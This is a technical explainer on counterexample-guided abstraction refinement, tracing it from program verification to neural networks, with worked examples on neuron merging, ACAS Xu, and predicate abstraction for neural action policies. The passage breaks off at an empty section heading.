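# Abstraction refinement for neural networks whose internal variables have no human meaning

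## How abstraction refinement works for programs, and what a neural network is to a verifier

Abstraction refinement is a technique in formal verification, the attempt to prove that a system such as a chip design, program or neural network always meets its specification. Most systems people want to verify are too large for a tool to examine directly, so the tool examines a simpler stand-in that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones. If no behaviour of the stand-in violates the specification, no behaviour of the original does either. If one does violate it, it may be one of the extras, in which case the tool makes the stand-in more precise and tries again.

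Researchers developed abstraction refinement on hardware and software, where the stand-in usually consists of statements about variables that engineers named and understood, such as that a program holds a lock or that one counter equals another. The values inside a neural network have no such names. They depend on parameters set by training, so anyone applying abstraction refinement to a network has to build the stand-in from something else.

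A verification method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. An *over-approximation* is a stand-in that allows every behaviour of the original system and possibly more. Checking only an over-approximation is sound but incomplete, as Jhala and Majumdar explain in *Software Model Checking* (2009), because the check can produce a counterexample, a behaviour that violates the property, even when the original system is safe. A counterexample is *spurious* if it exists on the stand-in but not on the original.

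*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) shows how a spurious run arises, using a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can follow "go", so the abstraction contains a run that stays on "go" forever. This run is spurious because the real light always returns to red.

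### Predicate abstraction on a five-line program

The usual way to build the stand-in for a program is predicate abstraction. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the program's state, such as "x is greater than 0". The abstraction replaces each state with a list of the truth values of a chosen set of predicates. With k predicates, there are at most 2ᵏ such lists at each line, however many values the variables can take, and a tool can explore them all.

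Jhala and Majumdar illustrate this with a simplified function from a device driver, which comes down to five lines:

```
1  LOCK = 0
2  do { LOCK = 1; old = new
3       if (*) { LOCK = 0; new = new + 1 }
4  } while (new != old)
5  if (LOCK == 0) error
```

LOCK is 1 while the program holds a lock and 0 otherwise. The asterisk in line 3 stands for a condition that depends on outside events, so the program can take either branch. The property to prove is that the program never reaches the error, which means it always holds the lock when the loop ends. This property is true because whenever line 3 releases the lock, it also changes `new`, which makes the loop run again.

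The natural starting predicates are LOCK = 0 and LOCK = 1, since the property involves only LOCK. After line 2, LOCK = 1 holds. After line 3 there are two abstract states, one with the lock and one without. Line 4 compares `new` with `old`, and neither predicate concerns those variables, so the abstraction must allow the loop to end from both states. One of the resulting paths takes the branch in line 3, leaves the loop without the lock and reaches the error.

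To test this path, a tool writes it as constraints, giving each new value of a variable a fresh name. Line 2 gives old = new₀, line 3 gives new₁ = new₀ + 1, and leaving the loop requires new₁ = old. No numbers satisfy all three, so the alarm is false. The contradiction involves the relation between `new` and `old`, so the remedy is to add the predicate new = old.

| Point in the program | With LOCK = 0 and LOCK = 1 only | With new = old added |
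|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | lock held | lock held, new = old |
| After line 3 | lock held; or lock free | lock held, new = old; or lock free, new ≠ old |
| After the loop ends | lock held; or lock free (false alarm) | lock held, new = old |

With the third predicate, only the state in which the program holds the lock can leave the loop. The other state returns to line 2 and leads to an abstract state the tool has already visited, so the exploration stops and the proof is finished. The proof covers any number of passes through the loop and any starting value of `new`.

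### The CEGAR loop

Clarke and colleagues automated this cycle for hardware and named it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Kurshan had proposed an earlier version in 1994, and a group at Microsoft automated the cycle for C programs at about the same time as Clarke's group. The cycle works as follows.

1. Build an abstract system. A function assigns every concrete state to an abstract state, and the abstract system can move from state A to state B whenever at least one concrete state in A can move to one in B.
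2. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds there, it holds for the original, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original system. If the replay succeeds, report a real violation and stop.
4. If the replay fails, split an abstract state so that the spurious counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

To replay a counterexample, the tool starts with the initial concrete states in the first abstract state, computes which states in the second abstract state they can reach, and continues along the path. If the set of reachable states becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last non-empty set shows where the abstraction was too coarse. Clarke and colleagues use a system with states 1 to 12, in four groups of three, and an abstract path through all four groups. Real runs along the path reach only state 9 in the third group, and state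 9 has no move into the fourth. State 7 has such a move, but no run reaches it. The spurious path exists because 7 and 9 share a group, so refinement separates them.

There are usually many ways to make the split, and the best one keeps the abstract system smallest. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and they used a quick method that gives a good enough split. For a system with finitely many states, the loop must end, because every split makes the groups smaller and a group cannot contain fewer than one state. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), two other verification tools failed, but the CEGAR implementation abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

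CEGAR has no such guarantee of terminating on software, because a program can have an unlimited number of states. Most of the evidence that it works on software anyway comes from SLAM, a Microsoft tool that checks whether Windows device drivers follow the operating system's rules. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by the tool's developers, reports that SLAM reaches a definite result more than 96% of the time on large classes of drivers. In one run of 100 drivers against 80 rules, with a limit of 20 minutes per check, over 97% of the 8,000 checks ended in a proof or a bug report. These conditions are favourable, because most driver rules concern the order of operations and need only a few predicates about data. SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines.

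### Where the new predicates come from

The missing predicate was easy to see in the lock example, but a tool has to find it mechanically, usually from the proof that the false error path is impossible. SLAM searches greedily for a small set of constraints that contradict each other. BLAST, a model checker from the University of California, Berkeley, originally took the basic statements that appear in a theorem prover's proof of the contradiction. Both tools then drop the numbering from the variables, so that new₁ = old becomes new = old, and add the result to their list of predicates.

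Jhala and Majumdar point out that these methods capture only relationships that are explicit in the program text. They describe a program with loops whose safety depends on two facts, x = y and x ≥ 0, neither of which appears in the text. Refinement from the text first yields the predicates x = 0 and y = 0, then x = 1 and y = 1, then x = 2 and y = 2. Each round removes one false alarm, but the refinement never ends.

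Interpolation is a more systematic way to extract a predicate. The tool cuts the impossible path at some line and writes one formula for the part before the cut and another for the part after. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first formula, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that appear in both. For the lock program, with the cut just before line 4, the first formula contains old = new₀ and new₁ = new₀ + 1, and the second contains new₁ = old. The interpolant is new₁ ≠ old, which is the fact the proof needs at that line.

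An interpolant also comes with a location, so the tool can track each predicate only where it matters. Jhala and Majumdar report that this made the CEGAR loop about ten times faster in experiments on device drivers. *Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) added interpolation to BLAST and applied it to C programs of more than 130,000 lines. Interpolation does not by itself prevent the endless sequence of predicates x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) addressed that problem by restricting the language of the interpolants. One version starts with predicates that contain only small constants and allows larger constants when no smaller predicate removes the counterexample. If the language contains sufficient predicates, the search will eventually find them.

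All of these methods describe the program using terms it already contains, such as `new`, `old` and LOCK. An interpolant can relate these terms in a way that no programmer wrote down.

### Neural networks and verification queries

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) multiplies the values of the previous layer by weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The work on abstraction mostly concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by 0. A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs 0. If Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of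 biases, then

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

for each hidden layer. The output layer uses the same formula without the ReLU.

To a verifier, a trained network is a large system of linear equations plus one max(0, x) for every hidden neuron, with the weights and biases as constants. It has no loops, and every input passes through the same number of steps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, contrast this with programs, which are hard to verify because of the length of the path to a bad state. The number of layers fixes that length in a network, so the difficulty comes instead from the width of the continuous space of values.

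A *verification query* asks whether some input in a given set makes the network produce an output in a given bad set. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) writes it as ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P the condition on the input and Q the condition on the output. Q describes the opposite of the desired property. If no input satisfying P produces an output satisfying Q, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Any input that does is a counterexample.

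One of their examples is a network with a single input x, two hidden neurons with values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Suppose that x lies between −1 and 2 and the property to prove is y ≤ 2. A quick way to check it is to push the bounds through the network. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 + 2·1 = 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to take their largest values at once, which no input produces. Splitting into cases proves the property. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is inactive and y = x, which is at most 2. If x < 0, the first is inactive and y = −2x, which is also at most 2.

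Current verifiers combine the two methods. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a sound and complete procedure that splits on whether neurons are active and tightens the bounds each time the search reaches a new case. Bound propagation alone would be incomplete. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes Marabou's predecessor, notes that rounding errors in the tool's floating-point arithmetic could in principle invalidate a result, even though the procedure is sound. Marabou can now produce proof certificates for a separate program to check, but not with all of its features switched on.

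### Local robustness and the reduction to one output

Researchers verify local robustness more often than any other property. A classifier is δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image classifier, this means that changing each pixel by up to δ cannot change the label. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, all of them within δ of x in every coordinate.

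Robustness involves several outputs at once. Suppose a network has three outputs, the highest one determines the label, and x has label 2. Robustness then fails if y₁ > y₂ or y₃ > y₂ somewhere in the neighbourhood. Elboher and colleagues turn such an OR into a bound on one number by adding a few neurons at the end of the network. Here the added neurons are t₁ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂) and t₂ = ReLU(y₃ − y₂), and the new output is z = t₁ + t₂. Neither t₁ nor t₂ can be negative, so z is above 0 exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds. An AND uses the minimum of two numbers, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) is above 0 exactly when both a and b are. Nesting these constructions handles other combinations, and the added neurons are few compared with the rest of the network.

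The reduction gives over-approximation a simple meaning. Let the desired property be N(x) ≤ c for a constant c. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) defines a second network N̄ as an over-approximation of N if N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x that satisfies P. If N̄ never exceeds c on those inputs, neither does N. If the verifier finds one where N̄(x) > c, running N on that input shows whether the counterexample is real. For a program, the same test requires a solver to reason about a whole path.

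### The ACAS Xu networks and the cost of size

Much of the work on network abstraction reports results on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers trained the networks to replace the system's original lookup table, which reduced the storage needed from more than 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. Each network has 5 inputs, 300 hidden ReLU neurons in 6 layers and 5 outputs. The inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

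Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and it held for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computation in total, and ran out of time on the other four. They also tested local robustness at five points. At one of them, changing the inputs by up to δ = 0.05 could change the advice, but they proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. These networks have 300, which is still tiny compared with practical networks.

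These running times arise because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. Katz and colleagues gave the original argument, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in it. The repaired proof encodes logical formulas as networks, with one input per true-or-false variable. This requires forcing an input between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1, which the original construction failed to do. The repair uses the sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½ and equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

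Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Once a verifier fixes each neuron as active or inactive, every equation becomes linear, and linear programming solves the resulting problem in polynomial time. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ ways to fix them, so a bound on n also bounds the number of linear problems. For n = 300 that number is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real verifiers avoid nearly all of these cases. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the others. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every neuron added.

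Abstraction for networks therefore mostly aims to reduce the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons so that the output can only grow. This step depends on the weights and does not require saying what any neuron represents.

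## What meaningful variables contribute to a proof

Work on neural networks often merges neurons instead of choosing predicates, and researchers explain this by pointing to the lack of meaningful variables inside a network. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A useful abstraction needs predicates over the variables that make up a system's state.
2. For programs, a few short predicates usually suffice, because programmers maintain simple relationships between variables to make their code work.
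3. The hidden neurons of a network offer no comparable vocabulary, because training adjusts their weights to reduce error on data, whether or not any simple relationship holds between their values.

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, contrast neurons with program states. A program state consists of the values of variables, so a tool can drop the irrelevant ones. A neuron is not a state of the system and has no such parts, so it is unclear what a tool should drop or what it would mean for two neurons to be similar. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast with predicate abstraction and distinguish two substitutes. A syntactic method compares neurons by their incoming weights, and a semantic method compares them by their values on sample inputs.

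### Short predicates and understandable predicates

The CEGAR loop needs predicates over the state, but it works with any function that assigns concrete states to abstract ones, because such a function can always be written as predicates of the form "the state belongs to group 3". The proof is sound whether or not the groups mean anything to a person. In practice, a tool also has to decide which groups can lead to which others and finish with a manageable number of groups, and short predicates help with both.

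The premise about programmers combines two claims, that short predicates exist and that they use terms people understand. The proof of the lock program from the previous section needs only the first. If someone renamed LOCK, `new` and `old` to v₁, v₂ and v₃, every step of the proof would stay the same, because interpolation works without human help. The programmer contributed by writing code for which the short equation `new = old` is enough.

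Readable variables do not guarantee that refinement succeeds either. Jhala and Majumdar give an example of a program that a person can easily follow but on which refinement never ends. So the existence of short predicates probably matters more than whether anyone understands them.

The claim that networks have no vocabulary confuses single variables with whole states. A program state is the full list of variable values, together with the current line. Its counterpart in a network is the *activation vector*, the list of values that all neurons of one layer take on one input, together with the layer's number. A single neuron corresponds to a single variable. Ashok and colleagues are right that a neuron has no inner structure, but neither does the variable `old`. An activation vector has as much structure as a program state, and "neuron 3 is larger than neuron 5" is a valid predicate on it.

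We have no reason to expect that a few such predicates will settle a query about a network, because nobody designed its layers so that short equations would hold there. Some networks may have short predicates anyway, but we have to check each one.

### Grouping states and grouping neurons

Because a neuron corresponds to a variable, merging neurons groups components of the system, whereas predicate abstraction groups its states.

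Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the hidden neurons be a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and let the output be y = 2a + b. We want to prove that y ≤ 2, which is true because a = x and b = 1 − x on this range, so y = x + 1. Bounding each neuron separately does not prove it, since a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 give only y ≤ 3.

Predicate abstraction groups the activation vectors (a, b) by the predicates they satisfy. The network can produce infinitely many of these vectors, such as (0, 1), (0.3, 0.7) and (1, 0), but they all satisfy a + b = 1 and a ≤ 1, so they fall into one group. Within that group, y = a + (a + b) = a + 1, which is at most 2. This completes the proof, and the network still has both neurons.

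Merging replaces a and b with one abstract neuron c that is at least as large as either, for instance c = ReLU(x + 1). Then 2a + b ≤ 3c, so a network with c as its only hidden neuron and 3c as its output is an over-approximation. But 3c = 3x + 3, which is at least 3 for every allowed input, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The proof relied on b being small whenever a is large, and merging the two neurons loses that relationship. Similarly, a program verifier that replaced `new` and `old` with one variable bounding both could no longer express new = old.

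| | Grouping states | Grouping neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group | Activation vectors from different inputs | Neurons of the same network |
| Result | A finite set of abstract states | A smaller network, still with infinitely many activation vectors |
| How a tool checks the result | It explores the abstract states | It runs a neural network verifier |
| Refinement | Add a predicate, which divides groups of vectors | Split an abstract neuron into several |
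| Bound in the example | y ≤ 2 | y ≤ 6 |

Merging loses much less when the neurons behave alike. If b were ReLU(0.9x), then c = ReLU(x) would be large enough, and 3c would exceed the true output by at most 0.1. The example makes predicate abstraction look easier than it is, because a relation like a + b = 1 is obvious with two neurons but might be very hard to find among hundreds.

### Predicates on the environment of a neural policy

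When a network controls something, meaningful variables are available outside the network, in its environment. A *policy* is a function that chooses an action in each state of an environment. In the work described here, the environment has whole-number variables with a limited range, such as the position of each block in a stacking task. A neural policy takes these values as input, computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. The policy is safe if it can never lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe state.

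Checking a single decision does not require a model of the environment. As *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains, an ordinary network verifier can determine whether a robot's policy ever picks "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. Safety over many steps is harder to verify. One approach, bounded model checking, encodes a whole run as a single formula with one copy of the network for each step. The formula soon becomes too large and covers only runs up to a fixed length.

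Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced an alternative called policy predicate abstraction. Its predicates are linear constraints on the environment's variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. The abstract system can move from abstract state A to abstract state B by an action if there is at least one concrete state s such that:

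- s belongs to A,
- the action is possible in s and can lead to a state in B, and
- the network picks that action in s.

Ordinary predicate abstraction has only the first two conditions. The third excludes behavior that the environment permits but the policy never produces. Each check involves one decision, so it needs one copy of the network. If no abstract path leads from a start state to an unsafe state, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

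In the 2022 experiments, the researchers wrote the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, point out that the method worked well only with a moderate number of predicates. If there are too few, each abstract state covers a large region of network inputs and queries about the network take a lot of computation, while too many make the number of abstract states grow very large. They automate the choice of predicates with a CEGAR loop that starts with none.

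### Spurious paths caused by the network's decisions

An abstract path to an unsafe state can be spurious for two reasons. The environment may not permit the sequence of actions, as with programs, or it may permit the sequence but the network would choose a different action at some step.

Suppose a vehicle is d steps from a wall and carries a constant load w. It can drive forward or stop, and d = 0 is unsafe. Every start state has w = 5 and d ≥ 1. The network's policy is to drive forward when d is 2 or more. At d = 1, the policy is to stop if w is above 2 and drive forward otherwise. The policy is safe from these start states because w stays at 5, so the vehicle always stops at d = 1.

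With d = 0 as the only predicate, all states with d ≥ 1 form one group. The abstract system can move from this group into the wall, because the group contains the state d = 1, w = 2, where the network drives forward. We call such a state a witness for the transition. To replay the path, the tool starts at d = 1, w = 5. Driving forward from there would hit the wall, but the network stops.

Ideally, the new predicate would describe the network's decision boundary, the line between the states where it picks one action and those where it picks another. Vinzent and colleagues leave that to future work and use two approximations:

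- **Concretization exclusion** separates the replayed state from all other states. In the example it adds d ≤ 0, d ≥ 2, w ≤ 4 and w ≥ 6.
- **Witness splitting** separates the replayed state only from the witness. The two states differ only in w, so it adds the single predicate w > 2.

After witness splitting, the states with w > 2 form their own group, and no transition leads from that group into the wall. This proves the policy safe. The new predicate matched the decision boundary by luck. If the solver had returned w = 0 as the witness, the new predicate would have been w > 0, and the loop would have needed more rounds.

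On longer paths, the tool also computes what must be true before each earlier action for each new predicate to hold later. For example, for d ≥ 2 to hold after a step forward, d ≥ 3 must hold before it. The abstraction can then track the predicate along the whole path.

The replay tests only one concrete path per round, so it can miss a real violation that starts from another state. A full test would need a copy of the network for every step, which the method aims to avoid. The loop is still complete, because every refinement splits a group and the environment has finitely many states.

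### Results on planning benchmarks

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies on planning tasks that involved stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles, or delivering packages by truck across a bridge with limited capacity. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours per policy, the tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 problems, most of them easier ones, but solved three fewer overall.

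The researchers also encoded the policies for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. It found violations in all six unsafe policies, sometimes much faster, but proved none of the policies safe. The violations were at most four steps long, which suits methods that examine short runs.

The results also show how the number of predicates depends on network size. The table lists three block-stacking tasks in which the tool proved all the policies safe. Cost-aware policies also take the cost of moving each block as input.

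| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Predicates at the end | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 / 32 / 64 | 19 / 20 / 20 | 9 / 13 / 82 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 / 32 / 64 | 40 / 38 / 34 | 255 / 281 / 5,934 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 16 / 32 / 64 | 26 / 26 / 29 | 370 / 604 / 25,082 |

Among networks with at most 128 hidden neurons, larger ones needed about the same number of predicates as smaller ones, though they took far longer to check because network size affected every query. The number of predicates rose with the size of the environment. This fits the view that short predicates matter more than understandable ones. The loop chose its predicates without using what any variable stands for. The environment's variables helped because a few dozen simple constraints on them were enough to explain why the policy is safe.

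*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the puzzle and truck policies in its benchmarks never reach their goal, so they are useless in practice. That leaves the 18 block-stacking policies, of which the tool proved 12 safe and 1 unsafe.

### Later work on policy predicate abstraction

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable on which the two states differ, even if that variable doesn't affect the network's decision. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to select only the relevant variables in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*. Their tool looks for variables that can move from the witness towards the replayed state without changing the network's decision, and adds predicates only for the others. They compared seven configurations on 18 problems,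 with ten random seeds each, and none was clearly best. On half the problems, even choosing variables and thresholds at random took a time within an order of magnitude of the best configuration's. They suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show a difference.

Jain and colleagues replaced the network with a tree ensemble, a sum of decision trees that each compare one variable at a time with a threshold. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies, and in most tasks the ensembles performed about as well. The ensembles were often orders of magnitude faster to verify, and the tool proved some of them safe within seconds when the original network timed out after 12 hours. One likely reason is that a tree's internal tests are already short predicates on the environment's variables. The specialised solver was also important, since general-purpose solvers were at least ten times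 slower on all but the smallest problems.

The same paper contains the first results for real-valued variables, on a small wheeled robot that must not drive into a wall. For a safe neural policy, the verification time stayed constant as the robot started farther from the wall and needed more steps to reach it. The tool found the same small reason for safety each time.

Predicate abstraction is not always the best method, even with meaningful variables. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) instead computes the exact set of reachable states and stores it as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph. On one task with eight blocks, its best configuration took 1,459 seconds, while policy predicate abstraction took 12,140. The comparison covers only tree ensembles, which are easier than neural networks to translate into such diagrams.

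*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to environments with random outcomes, where the aim is to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A counterexample in this setting is a set of paths whose combined probability is too high, and some sets contained more than 10,000 paths. The tool completed its analysis on 16 of 32 problems. For one four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, it placed the worst-case probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. In 10 of the 16 completed cases, the probability was above 0.95, so the tool proved the policy dangerous.

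All these methods need access to the policy's parameters and a formal model of the environment. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) identifies these requirements as limits on where the approach applies. An image classifier makes a single decision and has no sequence of environment states to abstract. To simplify such a network, a verifier has to work with its neurons and weights.

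## Merging neurons by the direction of their effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues shrink a network by merging pairs of hidden neurons in a way that can raise the output but never lower it, so any upper bound on the smaller network's output also holds for the original.

Merging does not work for every pair of neurons. Suppose the output is a − b, where a and b are ReLU neurons. If one abstract neuron replaced both, its outgoing weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the merged network would output 0 even when a is larger than b. Merging fails here because overestimating a raises the output, while overestimating b lowers it. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that every hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction.

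### Sorting neurons into four classes

The rewriting replaces a neuron with several copies. Each copy has the same incoming weights as the original neuron, so it always takes the same value. Each of the original's outgoing edges (weighted connections to neurons in the next layer) belongs to exactly one copy. The next layer therefore receives the same sums as before, so the rewritten network computes the same function.

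A neuron is *pos* if all its outgoing weights are positive and *neg* if they are all negative. It is *inc* if increasing its value never lowers the network's output, and *dec* if decreasing its value never lowers the output.

The sorting starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards. Once a layer is sorted, the effect of each edge into it depends on the edge's sign and the class of the neuron it leads to. Increasing a neuron's value raises the output through a positive edge to an inc neuron. It also raises the output through a negative edge to a dec neuron, because lowering a dec neuron raises the output. Through the other two combinations, the increase lowers the output.

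| Class of the copy | Outgoing edges | Effect of raising its value | Incoming weights after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive, to inc neurons | output rises or stays | maximum |
| neg, inc | negative, to dec neurons | output rises or stays | maximum |
| pos, dec | positive, to dec neurons | output falls or stays | minimum |
| neg, dec | negative, to inc neurons | output falls or stays | minimum |

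A neuron with all four kinds of edges needs four copies, so the rewriting can multiply the number of hidden neurons by up to four, from 300 to 1,200 in an ACAS Xu network. Neurons in the last hidden layer need no copies, since each has only one outgoing edge. In earlier layers, most neurons probably need all four copies, because trained weights usually have both signs and the next layer usually contains both inc and dec copies.

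### The merge rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and the same class. For each neuron in the previous layer, the abstract neuron's incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones. Elboher and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity, while Liu and colleagues treat a bias like an incoming weight.

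*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x, hidden neurons ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), and output 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x). Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x). At x = 20, the original network outputs 680 and the merged network outputs 1,400. The overestimate is large because the incoming weights, 10 and 1, are far apart.

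Elboher and colleagues therefore prefer to merge neurons with similar incoming weights. For each pair in the same layer and class, their tool finds the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, and it merges the pair for which this difference is smallest. It can stop as soon as the abstract network violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs, or continue until no pairs are left to merge. At that point, which they call saturation, each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each class. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons shrink to at most 24 neurons in total.

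### Why the output never falls

Elboher and colleagues state this as a lemma and give the intuition, but omit the proof for lack of space. The lemma can be proved in four steps. Here, a change in a neuron's value is *safe* if it raises an inc neuron, lowers a dec neuron, or leaves the value unchanged.

1. **Safe changes cause only safe changes.** Suppose the values in one layer change safely. By the table above, every edge then pushes inc neurons in the next layer up and dec neurons down, if it has any effect. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the next layer also changes safely. The same holds for each later layer up to the output, which is inc and so does not fall.
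2. **The abstract neuron errs in the safe direction.** Take two inc neurons whose incoming weights from some earlier neuron are w and w′, and let u be the value of that earlier neuron. Since u comes out of a ReLU, it is not negative, so max(w, w′)·u is at least as large as both w·u and w′·u. Adding over all earlier neurons and applying ReLU shows that the abstract neuron is at least as large as each of the two it replaces. For dec neurons, the minimum makes it at most as large as each.
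3. **A merge amounts to changing two values.** Let t be the value of the abstract neuron, and let r and s be the old outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer. The abstract neuron contributes (r + s)·t = r·t + s·t, which is what the two old neurons would contribute if both had the value t. By step 2, changing both values to t is safe, so by step 1 the output does not fall.
4. **Merging can continue.** All edges from one class to another have the same sign or are zero. Taking maxima, minima and sums preserves this, so every neuron still belongs to its class after a merge, and the first three steps apply to the next one.

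Step 2 fails if an incoming value is negative, which can happen only in the first hidden layer, because it receives the network's inputs. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, both hidden neurons are pos and inc, and merging them gives 3·ReLU(x). At x = −1 the original network outputs 2 but the merged network outputs 0, so the merge is unsound. Elboher and colleagues state the lemma for every input, though they mention the nonnegativity condition in a worked example.

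Measuring each input from its lower bound fixes this. With z = x + 1, which is never negative here, the neurons become ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(−z + 1). Merging them by taking the larger weight and the larger bias gives ReLU(z + 1), and 3·ReLU(z + 1) is never below the original output. However, this bound is very loose, since it reaches 12 when the true maximum is 2.

The order of merges can also affect the result, as Liu and colleagues show with neurons in two neighbouring layers. Suppose inc neurons a and b feed inc neurons c and d, with weight 1 from a to c, 3 from a to d, 4 from b to c and 2 from b to d. Merging c and d first leaves weights of max(1, 3) = 3 from a and max(4, 2) = 4 from b, and merging a and b then adds these to give 7. Merging a and b first gives weights of 1 + 4 = 5 to c and 3 + 2 = 5 to d, and merging c and d then leaves 5. Both networks are sound, but the one with weight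 5 is tighter. Whatever the four weights are, merging the earlier layer first never gives a larger final weight in this situation, because the maximum of two sums is at most the sum of the maxima.

### Three neurons merged into one

The following network uses incoming weights from an example by Elboher and colleagues, with simpler outgoing weights. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
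- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)
- y = v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

All three neurons are largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where their values are 1, 4 and 2. The true maximum of y is therefore 7.

Each neuron has a single outgoing edge, with weight 1, to the output. All three are therefore pos and inc, and no copies are needed. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives the incoming weights max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1 and the outgoing weight 2. Merging the result with v₃ leaves the incoming weights at 4 and −1 and raises the outgoing weight to 3. The abstract network is

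ȳ = 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),

and its maximum is 12, again at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

A verifier can prove y ≤ 15 using the abstract network, because ȳ never exceeds 12. It can't prove y ≤ 9 this way, even though that property is true of the original network. It might return x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, which is spurious because ȳ is 12 at that input but y is 7.

A property can be false even when the verifier returns a spurious counterexample. The property y ≤ 5 is false, since y reaches 7, but the verifier might return x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, where ȳ = 6 and y = 3.5. That counterexample is spurious, and the verifier would still not have found the real violation at x₁ = 1.

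### Two classes and frozen neurons

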